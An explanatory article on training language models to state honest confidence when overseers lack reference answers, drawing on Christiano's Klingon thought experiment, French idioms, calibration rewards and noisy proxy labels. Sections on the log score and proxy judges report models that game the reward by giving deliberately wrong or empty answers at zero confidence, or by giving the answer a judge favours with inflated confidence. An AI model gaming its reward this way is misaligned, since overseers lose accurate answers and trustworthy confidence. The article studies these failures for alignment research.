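# Training language models to express uncertainty when no reference answers exist

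## The problem: a model that may know more than its overseer can check

A language model is a program that learns a great deal about languages and the world by learning to predict text. Developers then train it further by grading its answers to questions. For many questions, they compare the model's answer with a reference answer, which people have already accepted as correct. Other questions have no reference answer, and the overseer, the person or system that grades answers during training, may be unable to supply one because the model has processed far more of the relevant text than any person could read. How to train a model to answer such questions as well as it can, and to state how sure it is, remains an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people directing them intend.

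In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem as a thought experiment about translation. A developer has plenty of text in English and in Klingon, the invented language of *Star Trek*, but no Klingon sentence comes with an English translation, and nobody speaks both languages. The developer trains a model on the mixture until it writes fluently in both. The model presumably has much of what it needs to explain a Klingon phrase to an English speaker, because it can predict when the phrase will occur and what will follow it. But it was trained only to continue text. Christiano asked which training objective would make the model "try its best" to explain the phrase.

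He gave two examples of the answers he had in mind. The model might reply that one phrase is an idiom that people often use to express great uncertainty. It might reply that another is a word for a small animal familiar to most Klingon speakers, "kind of like a frog", and add that it is not really sure. A model that had to produce only a translation would write "frog" for the second, and the English reader would picture the wrong animal without knowing that the word was a guess. The longer answer gives what the model has good evidence for (the animal is small and familiar) and adds a rough comparison, marked as doubtful.

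A French idiom shows the same difficulty in a language where the answer is easy to look up. *Poser un lapin* literally means "to put down a rabbit". As an idiom it means "to stand someone up", according to *5 lesser-known and/or funny French idiomatic expressions*, a guide for foreign students from the language school CCFS Sorbonne. If an overseer who reads only English asks a model what the phrase means, the model might answer "to put a rabbit somewhere", "to play a trick on someone, as a conjuror does", or "to miss an appointment without warning the other person". All three answers are good English, and the overseer can't tell which is right.

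### How closely real models resemble the thought experiment

The thought experiment assumes that a model can understand two languages well and still be unable to translate reliably between them. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They collected web text in English, French, German and Spanish, and trained models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch with and without the documents that mixed languages, about 2% of the total. Without those documents, average translation quality fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a score that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Scores on questions asked in one language about a passage in another fell by about 10%, and scores on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. Most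 of the drop in translation quality came from losing parallel documents, which carry the same content in two languages, such as thesis abstracts and Airbnb listings. These made up only 14% of the bilingual material, but restoring them alone brought BLEU back to 20.2.

When asked to translate "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" into German, a model trained without bilingual documents wrote "his family" instead of "his kids". It also dropped the word "immediately" from a sentence about student grants. A reader could not detect either error from the German alone.

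*Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports a similar dependence at the level of single words. Models translated a word correctly more often if their training text contained it alongside its translation. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue that models translate by reading a sentence into internal features that all languages share and then writing from those features. Across 18 languages, a model's scores on a knowledge test, taken separately in the source and target languages, accounted for 74% of the variation in translation quality for one model and 51% for another. Adding a term for the interaction between the two languages barely improved the prediction. Further training on text in one language also recovered much of the gain from parallel text. These results seem to suggest less dependence on parallel text, but they are compatible with *Just Go Parallel*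 because Brinton and colleagues studied finished models, and they allow that such models may need parallel text early on to form the shared features at all.

So Christiano's premise is partly right. A model trained without bilingual text keeps much of its understanding while its translations get worse. But Shao and colleagues trace the failure to matching individual words across languages, which suggests that the model itself lacks some of the detail missing from its translations, and that better questioning would not bring it out. An honest answer from such a model would have to include the fact that this detail is missing.

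### Why a reference answer may be missing

Sometimes nobody available knows the answer. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) defines the correct translation of sperm whale communication as the one that an imaginary "mermaid" fluent in both English and the whales' language would give. Because the mermaid doesn't exist, this definition provides no reference answers.

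Their analysis also shows why doubt can outlast any amount of data. In one of their models a language is a network of facts, such as which animal eats which, and to translate is to match each item in the source network with an item in a larger English one. Given m source sentences, the error of the best-fitting translator stays, with high probability and up to a constant factor, below

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m)

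Here r and n count the items in the source and target networks, d is the average number of links per item, and α measures how much the two networks agree. Collecting more sentences shrinks the square-root term but not log n / (α²d), because more text can't resolve every ambiguity. For example, if two groups of three animals have the same pattern of who eats whom, no amount of text about eating is enough to tell the groups apart. A richer language (a larger d) leaves fewer such ambiguities. The result concerns how much information the text contains, and Goldwasser and colleagues say it doesn't provide a computationally efficient way to translate.

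In other cases the phrase has more than one correct reading. If a man *pose un lapin* on a kitchen table, the phrase probably refers to an actual rabbit. The Connexion's *Six commonly used French rabbit expressions* dates the idiom to around 1890 and traces *lapin* to prostitutes' slang for a client who left without paying, later extended to anyone who did so. In a novel of that period, *lapin* might therefore mean an unpaid bill or a missed appointment, and grading against a single reference translation would mark one defensible answer as wrong.

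The target language may also have no equivalent. Sperm whales perceive their surroundings by echolocation, and English has no everyday words for what that is like. Goldwasser and colleagues suppose that their mermaid would write "(something about echolocation)" instead. Christiano's frog-like animal is another example.

A single confidence number does not cover these cases because they call for different answers. Low confidence is appropriate for a whale call that nobody has deciphered. A well-informed reader of the rabbit sentence would instead give both meanings and say which one the context favours. A model could be certain what a Klingon word refers to and still need a whole English sentence to describe it.

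### Reward, reinforcement learning and calibration

A reward is a number that a training procedure attaches to an answer to indicate how good it is. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, use a common version of it. The model produces a group of different answers to the same input, a scoring function gives each one a reward, and the procedure compares each reward with the others in the group:

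advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives four explanations of *poser un lapin* that earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the best-scored explanation has an advantage of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the other two zero. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

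Training uses the same arithmetic whether or not true answers get higher rewards. If the scoring function gives the conjuror explanation a higher score, training makes that explanation more common. Likewise, a model learns to state its confidence well only if the reward depends on the confidence it states.

Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, either as a number or through hedges such as "possibly". Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. When a well-calibrated model says it is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of many answers, so one wrong answer at 70% does not show that a model is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model also may not be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model that explained 100 idioms, got 60 right and attached "60% sure" to every one would be perfectly calibrated,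 but its confidence would not help the reader decide which explanations to trust. Measuring calibration also requires counting the right answers, which nobody can do directly without reference answers.

### Why the obvious methods stall

The standard way to train a model on tasks that are hard to score by formula is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, and their choices become the reward. Christiano objects that the comparison itself fails here, because a person who knows no Klingon cannot say which of two English explanations of a Klingon sentence is better. The English-only overseer can judge whether an explanation of *poser un lapin* is clear and sounds plausible, so training would reinforce those qualities, and a confident wrong answer may have both.

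For French, the remedy is to hire someone who speaks it. Researchers do this routinely. In *Ouvia* (2026), a framework for measuring how usable speech translation is in conversation, two participants talk through a translation system while a bilingual validator independently checks whether the message came across. Christiano expected this remedy to stop working eventually. Most of what current models know came from some human, but a model that learns by searching over plans, or by writing code and testing what works, may acquire knowledge that no contractor has. If such a model gives an intuitive judgment that a business plan will make a lot of money, its user can follow the advice without being able to check it, or ignore it and perhaps fall behind competitors who do not.

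Debate, another proposal from alignment research, has two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge, in the hope that they reach a point simple enough for the judge to settle. Christiano's counterexample is a dispute over whether the Klingon word *qapla* means "great success" or "minor success". The debaters can quote passages that use the word, but each is weak evidence, so the judge would have to average over many. To interpret any one passage, the debaters must also agree on what the rest of it means, which may be no easier than the original question. A debater could also be right without being able to prove it, just as people fluent in Spanish and English don't remember the thousands of sentences that gave them their sense of a word.

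One proposed fix is for each debater to write a whole English–Klingon dictionary. The judge then picks a random Klingon passage and decides which dictionary helps more, so they don't have to settle arguments over single words. However, this would probably take too many resources to repeat throughout training, and a dictionary leaves out most of what a translator knows. Another idea, which needs no extra training, is to prompt the model with the opening of an English report in which researchers have studied a Klingon phrase and "concluded it roughly means", and let the model finish the sentence. At best, the model would predict what human researchers would conclude, but it may understand the phrase better than they would.

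Unsupervised machine translation, which learns from unmatched text in two languages, seems like the natural tool for the Klingon problem. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) start from a crude word-by-word dictionary derived from the unmatched text. They drop and shuffle some of the words in sentences and train a model to restore the originals. They also use back-translation, in which the model translates a sentence into the other language and then learns to recover the original from its own rough translation. On English-to-French image captions, this reached a BLEU score of 32.8, against 56.8 for the same system trained with parallel data. On news text, the scores were 15.1 and 28.0, and the unsupervised system did about as well as one trained on 100,000 sentence pairs.

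Bathla (2026) found in *Back-Translation Still Matters* that, with only 1,000 parallel sentence pairs each for Odia and Swahili, back-translation beat further training on plain text by 7.7 to 16.4 points on an automatic quality score. Attia and Fikri use the same idea to train a model that translates an English sentence into another language and back, with a reward based on how similar the result is to the original. Over six languages, this raised the average translation score of their smaller model from 34.9 to 36.5 and that of their larger one from 37.6 to 38.2.

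All of these methods reward consistency between two directions of translation, and a model can be consistent without being right. Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, describe two ways in which training collapses when the model starts out weak. If the model copies its input, the round trip returns the original sentence perfectly, so training does not push it away from copying. If it produces the same output whatever the input, the return direction learns to ignore the source. Mixing in about 2% of randomly paired sentences prevented both failures in their experiments.

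Scoring a translation by how well it converts back to the original can also favor a wrong rendering of an idiom over a correct one. A model that translates *poser un lapin* as "to put down a rabbit" can easily recover the French. A model that correctly writes "to stand someone up" may translate it back as a different French expression for missing an appointment and score lower. A hedged translation would score even lower, because "possibly to stand someone up, though I am not certain" adds words that were never in the French. Christiano objected that this whole family of methods cannot produce a model that describes its own uncertainty or explains a hard-to-translate phrase to a reader. He also saw no strong reason to think that the methods draw on everything the model understands, and they apply only to translation. He called his own alternative, a helper model whose explanations let a human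 predict the next Klingon word, a "vague hope".

### What a good objective has to reward

An objective that avoids these failures has to reward accuracy, informativeness and honest confidence. The explanation should be true of the phrase, tell the reader something useful, and express a level of certainty that reflects the model's evidence. The table gives four possible answers about *poser un lapin*. The percentages are invented and assume a model that is right about nine in ten idioms of this kind.

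| Answer | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "It is a French expression." | 99% | True and honestly stated, but useless to the reader |
| "It means to put down a rabbit." | 95% | Specific, wrong and overconfident |
| "It means to stand someone up." | 50% | Right and useful, but the reader may discard it |
| "It means to stand someone up, that is, to miss an appointment without warning." | 90% | Accurate, informative and honest |

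A reward that covers only part of the list pushes the model towards one of the bad rows. If the reward counts only truth and well-matched confidence, the model is safest saying as little as possible, as in the first row. If it counts detail that nobody can check, the model gains by inventing detail. An overseer who reads French could reward the last row directly, but one who reads only English needs some other signal that tends to be higher for the last row than for the rest.

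## How confidence is rewarded when correct answers are known, and what a substitute label does to it

Suppose the overseer has a reference answer. A dictionary confirms that *poser un lapin* means "to stand someone up", and a program can compare each of the model's explanations with that entry. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Admitting ignorance scores 0, the same as a confident mistake, so the model does best by always guessing. A lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, so the model also has no reason to state its confidence accurately.

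A proper scoring rule gives it one. This is a score for probability statements whose expected value is best when the speaker reports the probability they actually hold. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added it to the usual reward and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

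reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

### Why honesty pays under this reward

Let p be the chance that the answer is right, given what the model knows. With probability p the model earns 1 − (1 − q)², and otherwise it earns −q². On average it earns

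p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating the confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. If the model has a 0.6 chance of being right about *poser un lapin*, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

An honest model's expected reward is therefore p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "to stand someone up" and 0.3 to "to play a trick on someone", the expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second.

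The same formula rewards a model for giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of idioms and 30% of the time on the other half. If it gives 60% confidence every time, its average reward is 0.36 per answer. If it gives 90% on the first half and 30% on the second, its average reward is 0.45, the mean of 0.81 and 0.09.

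Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier part alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, loses 0.24 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer given with 0% confidence loses nothing. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier part alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

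The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score, or log score, pays ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also proper, but it has no lower limit, since ln q falls without end as q approaches zero. Add it to the correctness reward, and an honest answer at p = 0.6 earns on average

0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

The model could instead say that *poser un lapin* is a kind of cheese and give that answer 0% confidence. The answer would be wrong, as intended, so the reward would be ln 1 = 0, which is higher than the reward for a sincere attempt.

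Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, calculate that under the log version, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more than an honest attempt whenever p, the chance that the attempt is right, is below about 0.65. Their general test for proper rewards of this kind is that a right answer at almost zero confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer at the same confidence. RLCR passes because both earn about 0, but the log version fails because the right answer earns a very large negative reward. Doubling the weight of the Brier part also fails the test, because the right answer then earns −1, and deliberate errors earn more than honest attempts when p is below 0.5.

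### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers deliberately varied whether these included both, one or neither of the relevant ones, so the model sometimes had to answer from memory. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong with its answer, and then stated its confidence.

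The table compares the result with the untrained model and a model trained only on correctness. Calibration error here means the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
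| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error, while accuracy fell by about one point. The model also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 0.50 (no better than chance) to 0.69. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers merely asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

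On the six datasets it had not trained on, the RLCR model had an average calibration error of 0.21, which is less than half that of the correctness-only model but still large. The error also varied a lot between datasets. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which the model got only 12% right. On CommonsenseQA the model answered 91% correctly but had an error of 0.30 because it was badly underconfident. The correctness-only model had a lower error there, 0.09, only because it claims 85–100% confidence on everything and the dataset is easy.

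One SimpleQA question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The correctness-only model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and noted that he was not a well-known figure in oceanography. It still made up an answer, but a reader who saw the low confidence would know not to rely on it.

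Later tests found a larger loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, RLCR scored 54.8% against 56.9% for correctness-only training with Qwen2.5-7B, and 52.1% against 59.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On unfamiliar kinds of question, RLCR cut the Llama model's calibration error from 0.53 to 0.28. Their own method has the model state a second confidence during its reasoning. It adds one penalty for a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and another for the confidence stated in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered much of the lost accuracy and lowered the error on unfamiliar questions to 0.19. But with these penalties, the reward is no longer proper. If both had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming about 48%. Some of the improvement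 may therefore come from lowering the confidence of models that were already overconfident.

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to leave the answer out of the training. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer a question, then treats the answer as fixed and trains only the confidence that follows, using the log score. It clips the confidence just short of 0 and 1 to keep the score finite. Since the reward cannot change the answer, it cannot teach the model to answer badly on purpose.

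With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Without further training, the same model's calibration error also fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions. On CommonsenseQA, its calibration error did not improve, but its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The drawback is that the model doesn't learn to answer better. Damani and colleagues also trained confidence separately from answers, using the Brier score, and got a calibration error of 0.08 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 when they trained the two together.

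### Do models really learn to answer wrongly on purpose?

Until recently, the evidence against the log score was mixed. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier score instead, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, about three points less than RLCR.

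Tan and colleagues found the behaviour on ordinary datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with two of the paragraphs removed at random, and split the results by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
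| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two rewards that fail their test lost accuracy at every level, with the largest proportional losses on hard questions, where p is low and the rewards most favor giving up. Models trained this way sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, accuracy under both rewards fell to almost zero. On ordinary HotpotQA it fell by only about a point, which is consistent with what Damani and colleagues had seen.

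The hard questions matter most to an overseer who reads only English. A model asked about the small Klingon animal is probably far less than 65% sure of "kind of like a frog". Under the log version, it would learn to say nothing useful while its calibration looked excellent. Reducing the log score's weight can make it safe. Tan and colleagues cut it to about a fifth of its original weight, which satisfies their test for all confidences above roughly half a percent, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

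Their study also shows that rewards with the same optimum can produce models that behave differently. The Brier score penalizes a model equally for being 20 points overconfident or 20 points underconfident. Other proper rewards penalize one direction more, and models trained with them tended to err in the other. A developer worried about overconfident translations could choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more, but the reward that most discouraged overconfidence also cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

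### Replacing the correct answer with a proxy label

All of these results depend on a program that has access to the correct answer. Without one, the developer has to use a proxy label, which accepts or rejects each answer. The label might come from a majority vote among the model's own answers or from another model acting as a judge. Suppose it accepts right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b.

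The reward now depends on acceptance instead of correctness. An answer that is right with probability p is accepted with probability

r = ap + b(1 − p)

Damani and colleagues prove their result for any yes-or-no signal, so it applies here with r in place of p, and the model does best by stating q = r. With the invented values a = 0.9, b = 0.4 and p = 0.5, r is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, so a model that is right half the time learns to state 65% confidence.

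The size of the error depends on p. With the same a and b:

| Chance of being right | Confidence the model learns to state |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% |

The model's stated confidence never falls below 40%, even when it could identify the answer as wrong, because the proxy accepts 40% of wrong answers. Its confidence also never rises above 90%. The model is overconfident whenever its chance of being right is below 80%, which includes most of the cases where a warning would help the reader. The developer cannot find the problem by checking calibration against the same proxy labels, because the model is perfectly calibrated to them.

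A noisy label does much less damage to accuracy. As long as a is greater than b, and both are the same for every answer, r rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right still earns the most. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports this with experiments on rewards based on unit tests, which automatically check a program's behaviour. When the verdicts were wrong 5% of the time for both right and wrong programs, the best score in training was 0.89, compared with 0.87 when they were wrong 30% of the time. The gap looks small partly because the scale is narrow. Even random verdicts, wrong 50% of the time, gave a best score of 0.78, presumably because the model could already do much of the task. The runs also shared a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little. Still, verdicts that were wrong 30% of the time kept most of the benefit for accuracy, although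 they would teach a model that is always right to state 70% confidence.

Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since errors in checking answers may affect the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues had encountered a related problem in mathematics, where automatic checkers can misjudge answers written in an unexpected form. They found that such errors can destabilise training, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Filtering idioms this way would remove the ones that matter.

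### Undoing the distortion

If the developer knows a and b, the distortion is easy to reverse. Solving the equation for p gives

p = (r − b) / (a − b)

A stated confidence of 65% becomes (0.65 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.5, which is the true chance.

The developer can also correct the reward itself, so that the model learns to state p directly. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) sets out this approach for forecasts scored against noisy outcomes. Write R₁ for the reward the model would earn if its answer were known to be right, and R₀ for the reward if it were known to be wrong. The corrected reward is

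accepted: ((1 − b)R₁ − (1 − a)R₀) / (a − b)

rejected: (aR₀ − bR₁) / (a − b)

Averaged over the proxy's mistakes, a right answer then earns exactly R₁ and a wrong one R₀. In the example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, an answer stated at 50% earns 0.95 if the proxy accepts it and −1.05 if it does not. The proxy accepts 65% of such answers, so the average is 0.25, the same p² as with real reference answers. Stating 65% now earns only about 0.23, so the model no longer gains by exaggerating its confidence.

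Because of the division by a − b, the corrected rewards vary more when the proxy is worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and it takes more answers to average out the variation. If a equals b, the proxy provides no information about correctness and no correction exists. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) states this as a condition that the two error rates, b and 1 − a, must not add up to 1.

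A developer who misjudges the rates teaches the model the wrong confidence. If b is really 0.4 but the developer assumes 0.3, the model in the example learns to say 58% instead of 50%. If the developer assumes 0.5, it learns to say about 38%. Overestimating the noise does more harm than underestimating it by the same amount, because it makes the divisor smaller. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments on mathematics problems, although it measured accuracy, not confidence. A correction of this type still worked well with rates that were too low, but got worse as the rates became too high.

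### Why idioms break the conditions

The correction requires that a and b are known and are the same for every answer. Neither condition is likely to hold for idioms.

To measure the error rates, the developer needs a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. A bilingual speaker could supply one for French, but nobody could for Klingon or whale calls. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the method to forecasts of whether scientific findings will replicate, and calls finding a substitute with known error rates the "remaining challenge". It estimates the rates from many participants' forecasts on many questions, which requires further assumptions about how those forecasts relate to the truth.

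Even a good estimate of a proxy's error rate is an average, and the actual rate varies by phrase. Suppose the judge is a model that knows little French and mostly goes by whether an explanation sounds plausible. It might accept 10% of wrong explanations for idioms whose words hint at their meaning, but 70% for idioms as opaque as *poser un lapin*. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 40%, and a developer who measures it carefully will use b = 0.4 for both. Suppose also that the model being trained is right half the time on each kind, and that a = 0.9 for both. After the correction, it learns to say 20% on the transparent idioms and 80% on the opaque ones. Its average confidence is 50%, which matches its accuracy, so an overall check would not reveal that it is overconfident on the idioms where the judge accepts the most wrong explanations and underconfident on the rest.

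The rates can also differ between two answers to the same question, in which case the model may learn to give the wrong one. An English reader is more likely to connect rabbits with conjurors than with missed appointments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge accepts "to stand someone up" half the time and "to play a trick on someone, as a conjuror does" 80% of the time, whether or not they are right. Under RLCR's reward, the first answer earns at most 0.5² = 0.25 on average and the second 0.8² = 0.64. Training would lead the model to give the conjuror explanation and say that it is 80% sure, even if it had good evidence that the phrase means something else. No correction with a single a and b can reverse this, because the judge's verdict on each answer carries no information about whether that answer is right.

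## Ambiguous phrases: telling several right readings apart from not knowing

The rewards described so far treat every answer as either right or wrong, but a phrase can have several right readings. A model's uncertainty can therefore have two sources. The sentence around a phrase may leave its meaning open, so that competent readers differ over it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and it would remain even if the model had learned the language perfectly. Or the model may not have learned a phrase that all competent readers understand the same way, which is epistemic uncertainty.

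*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model should ask for clarification or abstain when a question is ambiguous, and should hedge or look for more information when it lacks knowledge. A translator often can't ask the author of a text what they meant. The next best answer is a list of readings, with a weight for each and the context that would decide between them. For *il a posé un lapin*, the model could write: "Most readers would take this to mean that he stood someone up, but about three in ten would picture a real rabbit. If the text mentions an appointment, the idiom is more likely. If it mentions a hutch, the animal is more likely."

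A model that doesn't know the idiom should answer differently, for example by making a less specific claim that is probably still true, such as "it seems to mean doing something unwelcome to another person", and marking any further guess as doubtful. If both models said "stood someone up, 70% sure", an overseer who reads only English wouldn't know whether to check the surrounding text or find someone who speaks French.

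### Scoring a distribution over readings

To reward a model for how it weights the readings, the developer can ask it for a probability for each one and compare these probabilities with the choice of a randomly drawn reader. With two readings, the Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences between each reading's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the reading the reader chose and 0 for the other.

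Suppose, with invented numbers, that 7 of 10 readers take a phrase figuratively and 3 literally. The forecast (0.7, 0.3) loses 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 against a figurative reader and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 against a literal one, which averages 0.42. The forecast (1, 0) loses nothing against a figurative reader but 2 against a literal one, which averages 0.60. If the developer instead reduces the ten readers to a majority label, the ranking reverses:

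| Forecast (figurative, literal) | Average loss against a random reader | Loss against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |

So majority labels punish the honest answer. In general, if a share πₖ of readers choose reading k and the model gives it probability qₖ, the average loss against a random reader is

Σ(qₖ − πₖ)² + (1 − Σπₖ²)

The model can change only the first sum, which is zero when its probability for each reading matches the share of readers who choose it. The rest, 0.42 in this example, comes from the readers' disagreement, and no forecast can reduce it. The formula also shows that the developer can train with one reader per phrase, provided that the reader is chosen at random and the model is trained on many phrases.

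If the model is rewarded with 1 for matching a random reader's answer and 0 otherwise, the figurative answer earns 0.7 on average and the literal one 0.3, so training pushes the model to give the figurative answer every time. *SanSi* (2026) describes a correction for models that choose among listed options, which subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. A model that picks the figurative reading 90% of the time then earns an average of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 when it picks that reading and 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 when it picks the literal one. Training therefore shifts probability to the literal reading until the split is 70/30, where both earn zero on average. This correction is equivalent to training on the Brier loss.

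### Measuring calibration when readers disagree

Majority labels distort evaluation as well as training. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which people judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair has 100 judgments, and the dataset's creators picked pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

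Baan and colleagues considered an ideal classifier that reports the exact share of votes for each option. Its top option always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower because the votes are split. Its calibration error by the usual measure was 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model they trained for the task, was right 74% of the time but had a lower calibration error, 0.14.

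Temperature scaling, a common repair, adjusts all of a model's probabilities by a common factor. It cut RoBERTa's error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between RoBERTa's probabilities and the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer sentence pairs had a nearly perfect match. To find out what distance was realistic, Baan and colleagues drew small panels of 20 votes and compared them with the full 100. Two such panels had almost identical patterns of error, while RoBERTa was much further off both before and after scaling.

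Their distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. It works well with a large panel, but it would be a bad training reward with one reader per phrase. In the 7-to-3 example, the average distance from a random reader is 0.30 for (1, 0) and 0.42 for (0.7, 0.3), so the model would score better by exaggerating the probability of the majority reading.

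### What a split vote means

A 7-to-3 vote could mean that seven people see only the figurative reading and three see only the literal one, or that all ten see both and had to pick one. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that the second explanation fits most ambiguous sentences. Its dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of English sentences. In about a third of the pairs, an ambiguity changes whether one sentence follows from the other. For each ambiguous pair, linguists wrote out the readings separately.

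One of the sentences is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car." Two of nine people said this contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car", and seven said it leaves the matter open. All nine said it leaves the matter open when the sentence began "I'm worried", and all nine saw a contradiction when it began "I'm sorry to share that". Over the whole test, agreement rose from 0.12 for the ambiguous sentences to 0.67 for the rewritten ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, 93.7% of people accepted every true reading of a sentence as possible.

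A reading can therefore be measured by the share of readers who would choose it first or by the share who would accept it as a possible meaning. For the cat sentence, about 20% of readers might choose "I'm sorry to share that" first, while over 90% might accept it. The developer has to decide which share the model should state, because a reward based on first choices trains the model to state a different number from a reward based on acceptance.

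The list of readings also needs a limit. Liu and colleagues cite a collection of parsed sentences in which 5% had at least 650,000 possible analyses, counting every possible scope of words like "every" and "some". They avoid this by counting a reading only if it changes the relation between the two sentences. An overseer could similarly ask only for readings that would change what they do with the translation.

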